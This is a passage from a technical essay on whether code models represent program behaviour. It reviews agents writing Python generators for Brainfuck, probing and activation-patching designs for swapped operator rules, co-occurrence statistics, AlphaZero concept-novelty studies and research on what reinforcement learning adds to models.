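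On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the best agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 24,500 bytes long and passed every test. When the researchers prohibited generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29, down from 79. GPT-5.4 xhigh had solved only five in the earlier study, so the interpreter and the saved files probably helped too.

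Written advice to use generators did little for weaker agents. A small library of working generator code, without solutions to any of the problems, helped Sonnet 4.6 solve 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, and GPT-5.4 mini solve 53, up from 5. Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7.

### What the answers reveal about representations

GPT-5.4 xhigh went from 0% to 100% on the same Whitespace problems. Its earlier failures reflected what it could write with little or no feedback and were a poor guide to whether it could work out the language's rules.

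Failure under swapped rules is just as ambiguous. A model that still answers 4 for `2 + 2` has applied the usual rule correctly. If it ran a 20-step program and arrived at the values that ordinary C would produce, that would be good evidence that it tracks behaviour under C's rules, even though it lacks the flexibility to replace them on request. People who understand arithmetic would probably make mistakes too if `+` temporarily meant subtraction. So failure to override a habit is evidence against a flexible representation of rules, but we can infer little from it about whether the model represents ordinary program behaviour.

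Success has several possible explanations too. A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, so it could first translate the program into ordinary notation and then execute familiar code. It could also apply the new rules directly as it reads. Both methods are sound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98% is compatible with either, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which rules the model's activations follow when it reads `+`.

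Metaprogramming is a similar strategy, with Python as the familiar notation. The generator must still produce correct Brainfuck commands, for example to copy a number from one memory cell to another. But the agent only has to work these out once, and it can check them with the interpreter. After that, the generator is saved in a file, and the agent can work on the problem in Python. Sonnet 4.6's improvement with the library shows how much of a high score can depend on code outside the model.

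The models may also have seen the esoteric languages in training. Sharma and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and GPT-5.4's training data is not public. Swapped operators are a cleaner test in this respect, since few programs on the internet use `+` for subtraction.

### Probing a model that has new rules

The direct way to settle the matter is to read the program state from the model's activations and check which rules it follows. Thimmaiah and colleagues cite Jin and Rinard's work on Karel, but their own study and the follow-up measure only what models output. The Karel experiment altered the rules only to test the probe, whereas this test would give the new rules to the model itself.

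Researchers would first train a simple probe on programs with standard rules to read a variable's value after each statement. They would then use the probe without retraining on programs with changed rules, so that it couldn't learn to convert the usual values into the new ones. The prompt would have to give the new rules before the program, and researchers would have to take the first readings before the model writes any reasoning, since later activations might just reflect what it has written.

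A useful first test defines a neutral symbol, `★`, as addition in half of the prompts and subtraction in the other half, with the same programs in both. A probe that works out the value from the program text alone cannot be right in both halves. If the probe's readout changes with the rules, the activations must contain information about the state under those rules. If the probe fails in both halves, the result is uninformative, because the probe may not transfer to unfamiliar symbols.

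The same probe could then test swapped operators on programs such as this:

```
x = 5 + 2
y = x + 1
```

Each combination of rules leads to a different value of `y`:

| Rule applied to the first line | Rule applied to the second line | `x` | `y` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 7 | 8 |
| Supplied | Supplied | 3 | 2 |
| Usual | Supplied | 7 | 6 |
| Supplied | Usual | 3 | 4 |

The probe's readings would be most useful alongside the model's answers. If the probe reads 3 and then 2 but the model answers 8, the model had the right state but reverted to the symbol's usual meaning when it answered. If the probe reads 7 and then 8 but the model eventually answers 2, the correct answer probably came from its written reasoning. Readings of 8 need care, because the probe might be adding the numbers itself. The neutral symbol helps detect this, and longer programs would make the arithmetic harder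 for a simple probe.

Activation patching could show whether the model uses the state. Researchers would run the model on the program once with standard rules and once with swapped rules, then copy the activations at the end of the first line from the standard run into the swapped one. If those activations supply the value of `x`, the model should subtract 1 from 7 and answer 6. An answer of 8 would suggest that the copied activations also carried the usual meaning of `+`.

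QwQ 32B would be a good model to start with, because its weights are public and its score depends heavily on the notation. If its activations followed the swapped rules equally well in both notations, the small-step failures would occur later, between the state and the answer. If its activations followed the rules only in K notation, the model would be failing to apply the small-step rules themselves.

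## Measuring what human-written code does not account for

Most of the tests so far alter a program, its language or its rules and check how a model responds. Researchers can also measure how much of a representation the human data explains and examine what is left over. They have developed one such method for English words and another for chess, but both would need changes to work on code.

### Predicting geometry from word counts

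Language models tend to arrange related words in regular shapes. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for the twelve months form a rough circle in calendar order, and those for historical years form a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes, which look like knowledge of the calendar, to how often words appear near each other.

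Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear close together (within 16 words in their experiments, with nearer pairs counting for more), and let P_i be the overall frequency of word i. From these they compute

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

M is 0 if two words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. If each word makes up 1% of the text, the probability that they appear together by chance is 0.0001. If the actual probability is 0.0003, then M = 0.0002/0.0002 = 1. For most pairs, M is close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), which is about 1.1 in this example.

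Simple models such as word2vec learn one fixed vector w for each word. In effect, they choose the vectors so that the product w_i · w_j comes as close as possible to M_ij, which means that the table of counts determines the geometry. For months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart two months are, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and prove that it makes the vectors follow waves. The two leading coordinates of month t are proportional to

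cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12),

which trace a circle. Further coordinates add faster and smaller waves. Years don't wrap around, so the same argument gives an open curve with ripples.

The researchers counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and plotted the shapes their theory predicts beside those in trained word vectors and in Gemma. The shapes match closely, although the theory typically gets their overall size wrong. This is impressive for a theory that uses only word-pair counts, especially since Gemma learned from different text and has a very different architecture.

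The mismatches are a warning for anyone studying the remainder. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, probably because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar for reasons unrelated to history. Its main direction for US states mostly separates names of two tokens, such as New York, from the rest. The mismatch for "May" is more interesting. The word is also a verb, which distorts its fixed word vector, but when the prompt makes clear that it means the month, Gemma's activations become more circular from layer to layer, which a theory with one vector per word can't explain.

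### Deleting the obvious evidence

Karkada and colleagues then set M to 0 for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding "May" because of its other meaning, still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from how often each month appears near other words. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". Even a table containing only the months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" didn't help.

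They explain this with a simplified model in which many words depend on the same hidden variable, the time of year. The time of year affects so much of the table that changing a few entries barely moves the table's leading directions.

Some experiments remove a convention from training code, for example by replacing every variable name. If a model trained on that code still represents counters, it may have learned to do so from `range`, `len` and `+= 1`, which appear near counters whatever their names are. The result therefore doesn't show that the model worked out what the program does.

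A representation that token counts can predict may still track program behaviour. Word counts reflect something real, the time of year, because people write about skiing in winter, and token counts in code could reflect behaviour in the same way. But researchers would have no evidence that the representation goes beyond the surface statistics.

### A version for code

Karkada and colleagues tested only natural language, and code presents a difficulty that months don't. "March" nearly always means the same thing, whereas `x` can have a different role in every program. The items to compare should therefore be individual variables in particular programs. A test might go like this:

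1. Choose an open model with public training code, and label variables by running the programs that contain them.
2. Count which tokens appear near each variable, and compute M with a row for each variable and a column for each token, using token frequencies from the whole corpus.
3. Factorise M to get a predicted vector w for each variable.
4. Collect the model's activations h for the same variables. On half of the programs, fit the matrix B that best predicts h from w.
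5. On the other half, compute the remainder r = h − Bw, and train a probe to read the variable's role from r.

If the probe fails, nearby tokens may account for all the role information that a simple probe could read. If it succeeds, researchers can check the result further with the edited programs from the study of variable roles. An edit that turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder should move the remainder in the direction that separates the two roles.

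This would be a fairer baseline than Vasson and colleagues' text classifiers, because the frequencies and the factorisation could be computed from the full training corpus.

Researchers would then repeat the test with richer statistics, such as token order, longer contexts and syntax trees. The remainder would presumably shrink each time, and there is no natural place to stop. A table with the exact probability of every next token in every context would cover everything that next-token training rewards. Researchers who report a positive result would therefore have to name the statistics that the representation goes beyond, such as counts of token pairs within 16 tokens of each other.

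### Tracing code to its sources

Researchers can search the corpus for the source of a particular output instead of summarising it in a table. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a system that does this after a model has written code. The system combines a fast vector search with a comparison of text fingerprints, then returns the most similar training snippets and their authors. It requires access to the training data, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

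A close match is good evidence that the model had a human example to follow. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence of originality, because a model can combine several sources. Similarity also doesn't prove influence, since the model might have written the same code without that example.

The system traces outputs, not representations, but researchers could also use it to check that the forms proposed for testing variable roles are in fact rare.

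### Human concepts without human games

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and learned without human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses those estimates to look ahead.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that people use. They trained sparse linear probes on its activations for up to 100,000 positions. The concepts included king safety, piece mobility and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and from 116 functions the researchers wrote. As controls, they trained the same probes on the raw board and on random targets.

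The probes predicted many concepts better from the activations than from the board, and their accuracy rose during training. From 64,000 training steps onwards, the activations after ten layers explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, stayed hard to predict. McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the human concept.

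AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so the rules of chess and the goal of winning probably make these concepts useful to any strong player. The same may be true of some programming concepts. Any program that finds a maximum by reading values one at a time must remember the best value so far, so a model could arrive at the idea of a most-wanted holder without learning it from people. A concept that resembles a human one therefore didn't necessarily come from people. But code models have read millions of human-written loops, so they may have copied the concept, which AlphaZero could not have done.

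### Scoring novelty in chess

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for AlphaZero concepts that human play lacks. It ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, it computed the rank of the activations, meaning the number of independent directions they span.

| Positions from | Raw board | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
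|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

The board positions in AlphaZero's games and human games are about equally varied, but AlphaZero's games span 5% more directions at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. The evidence is only suggestive, because rank, the number of directions spanned, gives faint and strong directions equal weight. The network also learned from games like AlphaZero's, so it may be making finer distinctions between familiar positions.

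To find individual concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines from its search. A candidate concept is the sparsest vector v whose product with the activations is at least as high along the chosen line as along the others. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality. They then tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero through example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

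They scored the rest for novelty. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the main directions in the activations for human games, in order of importance, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be those for AlphaZero's games. The score for k directions is

N_k(v) = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²,

where both sums run from 1 to k. Each term is the part of v that the k directions can't reconstruct, so a positive score means that AlphaZero's directions do better.

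For example, take v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the coordinate directions. Suppose the main human directions are e₁ then e₃, and the model's are e₂ then e₁.

| k | Error with human directions | Error with model directions | N_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Less than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

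If the third human direction in the example is e₂, both errors and the score are 0 at k = 3. The human directions can express v, but only when the third is included, and it matters little in human games. A score can therefore be positive even when human play contains the concept but uses it less. The "human" directions also come from AlphaZero's network, so they describe how AlphaZero represents human games, not what the players were thinking. A grandmaster may know an idea that seldom appears in games.

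### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn the concepts. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

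Three players had 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth had 16, so together they answered 13 of 52 correctly before and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, but no comparison group studied random AlphaZero positions. The improvement may partly reflect familiarity with AlphaZero's style, especially since an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The new puzzles may also have been easier. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include a comparison with random positions, and the network learned more from examples of a concept.

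The grandmasters' comments suggest that much of the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas. In one puzzle, it moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's position. Human players know this trick, but AlphaZero uses it to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefits emerge only slowly. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives familiar concepts different priorities because it never learned the rules of thumb that people teach. This is still the best evidence in these studies that a network can contain useful distinctions that people didn't supply, though AlphaZero had no human examples to learn from.

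### What stands in the way for code

Code models are first trained on human code, so even a concept that scores as novel may have a human source. Chess researchers can compare AlphaZero with a large archive of human games, but a set of purely human programs is hard to define. Recent public code is partly machine-written. Older code mostly avoids this problem, but it includes output from conventional code generators and omits whatever programmers kept private or never wrote down.

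The human-written and model-written programs must also be comparable. In the chess study, both sides play the same game from the same starting position. Human repositories and model-written programs differ in their tasks, length, comments and formatting, and any of these differences could produce directions that look novel. A fairer design would use human solutions to programming contests from before AI assistants became common, and have a model solve the same problems. Researchers would standardise the names and formatting in both sets of solutions, then run them through the model and compute N_k for its features.

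Researchers would also need to know how large a score chance can produce. They could estimate this by splitting the human solutions into two halves and computing the score with one half in the model's place. A feature would count as a candidate only if its score with the model was clearly higher than this baseline. Even then, it would be new only relative to those contest solutions.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond its starting model

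Reinforcement learning on code is the stage of training most like AlphaZero's self-play. A model writes several programs for a task, software runs them against tests, and training makes the successful ones more likely. People usually choose the tasks and tests, but the reward doesn't depend on whether a program looks human. If code models acquire abstractions that people didn't supply, those abstractions are most likely to come from this stage.

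Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the methods of the time mostly made existing abilities more reliable. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

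1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a starting model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It scores 2% at k = 1 and about 92% at k = 128. If training produces a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, that model scores 50% at both values of k. Training has made the model much better on a single attempt but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small k, but their starting models overtook them at large k. The code tests used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming problems and a 14-billion-parameter model called DeepCoder. The starting models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend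 the range of problems it could solve.

These results show what a model can produce, but not how it represents programs. A starting model might reach a correct program once in 256 attempts by luck or by a different method, while the trained model has a representation that makes the solution easy to find. A model could also solve new problems by combining old representations.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) replied in *RL Grokking Recipe*, showing that the result depends on the training method. They turned the 2010 puzzle game Manufactoria into a small programming language with a syntax they devised. In one family of tasks, a program must accept sequences of colours that contain a given pattern. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%.

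When Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions, the model learned nothing because it never found one. They therefore first rewarded it for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved every test problem.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an ability that was practically absent before. Because the syntax was invented, the model is also unlikely to have recalled a program from its training data. But programmers have long known how to recognise a pattern in a sequence, so the ability was not new to people, and the researchers supplied the language and the graded rewards. In separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations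 of familiar skills, but poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

### Features before and after reinforcement learning

In 2026, several groups looked inside models for features that reinforcement learning had added. Most studied mathematics or other tasks besides coding, so their findings apply to code only indirectly.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from a small Qwen model and from later stages of its training on mathematics, so they could compare the same features across stages. About ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step. Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be both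 correct and in the required format, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The improvement was modest when format was ignored. Longer training did improve the reasoning itself, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% with format ignored.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a *crosscoder*, an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two or more models from one shared list of features. For each feature, let d_base and d_tuned be the directions that it adds to the two models' activations. The ratio

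‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for one found only in the tuned model. Most features were near 0.5. Training on worked solutions quickly added many specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning on the same data largely kept the original ones. A small set of features helped the trained models on several kinds of task. Strengthening these features in the original models also improved their performance, which suggests that those models could already use them.

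The one result for code supports the same conclusion. *SAEPO* (2026) used a fixed SAE to compare a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same text before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features remained in the top 1,000 after training. But a fixed SAE can only describe activations using the features it already has, so a new abstraction could easily end up in the reconstruction error. A new abstraction would also probably be rare at first, so it could easily fall outside the top 1,000.

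How many "new" features researchers find depends partly on the method they choose. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found an apparently new feature, exclusive to a trained 3-billion-parameter model, that was enough by itself to achieve the full steering effect. However, the method reserves part of its feature list for each model, so some features will be exclusive whether or not training created anything new. By contrast, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including pairs from different layers and from different stages of training, and two of the crosscoder designs produced no exclusive features.

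Schut and colleagues' score could provide a more neutral comparison if researchers replaced the activations from human games with those of the starting model. They would run a code model on the same programs before and after further training, then test whether the trained version's directions reconstruct a feature better than the starting version's. The two versions should have roughly the same coordinates because the trained version began with the starting version's weights. Researchers would also train a third version with rewards unrelated to correctness, to measure how much novelty any further training produces. A feature that passed would be new to the model, and researchers could then use the comparison with human solutions to test whether it was also missing from human code.

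All these studies used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. They suggest that reinforcement learning often strengthens what a model already has, but they are weak evidence about what the largest models of 2026 have learned from such training.

### Searching without a list of concepts

To apply any of these scores, researchers need candidate features, preferably ones they didn't specify in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are best suited to finding such features. They note that SAEs' most discouraging results come from tasks where the concept is known beforehand, such as detecting whether a text mentions a basketball player. SAEs have done better at discovering which concepts matter. For example, researchers have used them to find which qualities of a headline predict how many readers it attracts, and to discover that a model represented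 "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it wrote the line.

Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on human-written and model-written solutions to the same programming problems and list the features that best separate the two groups. They could then describe each feature as a property of programs and check new programs for that property directly. Because this check doesn't depend on the SAE, an unreliable feature would fail it.

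In this argument, "unknown" means that the researcher couldn't have named the relevant concept in advance, although people may understand it well once they see it. For example, someone who didn't know that surprise attracts readers would still be familiar with the idea of surprise. An SAE that reveals an unexpected feature in a code model has therefore not necessarily found a distinction that programmers lack.
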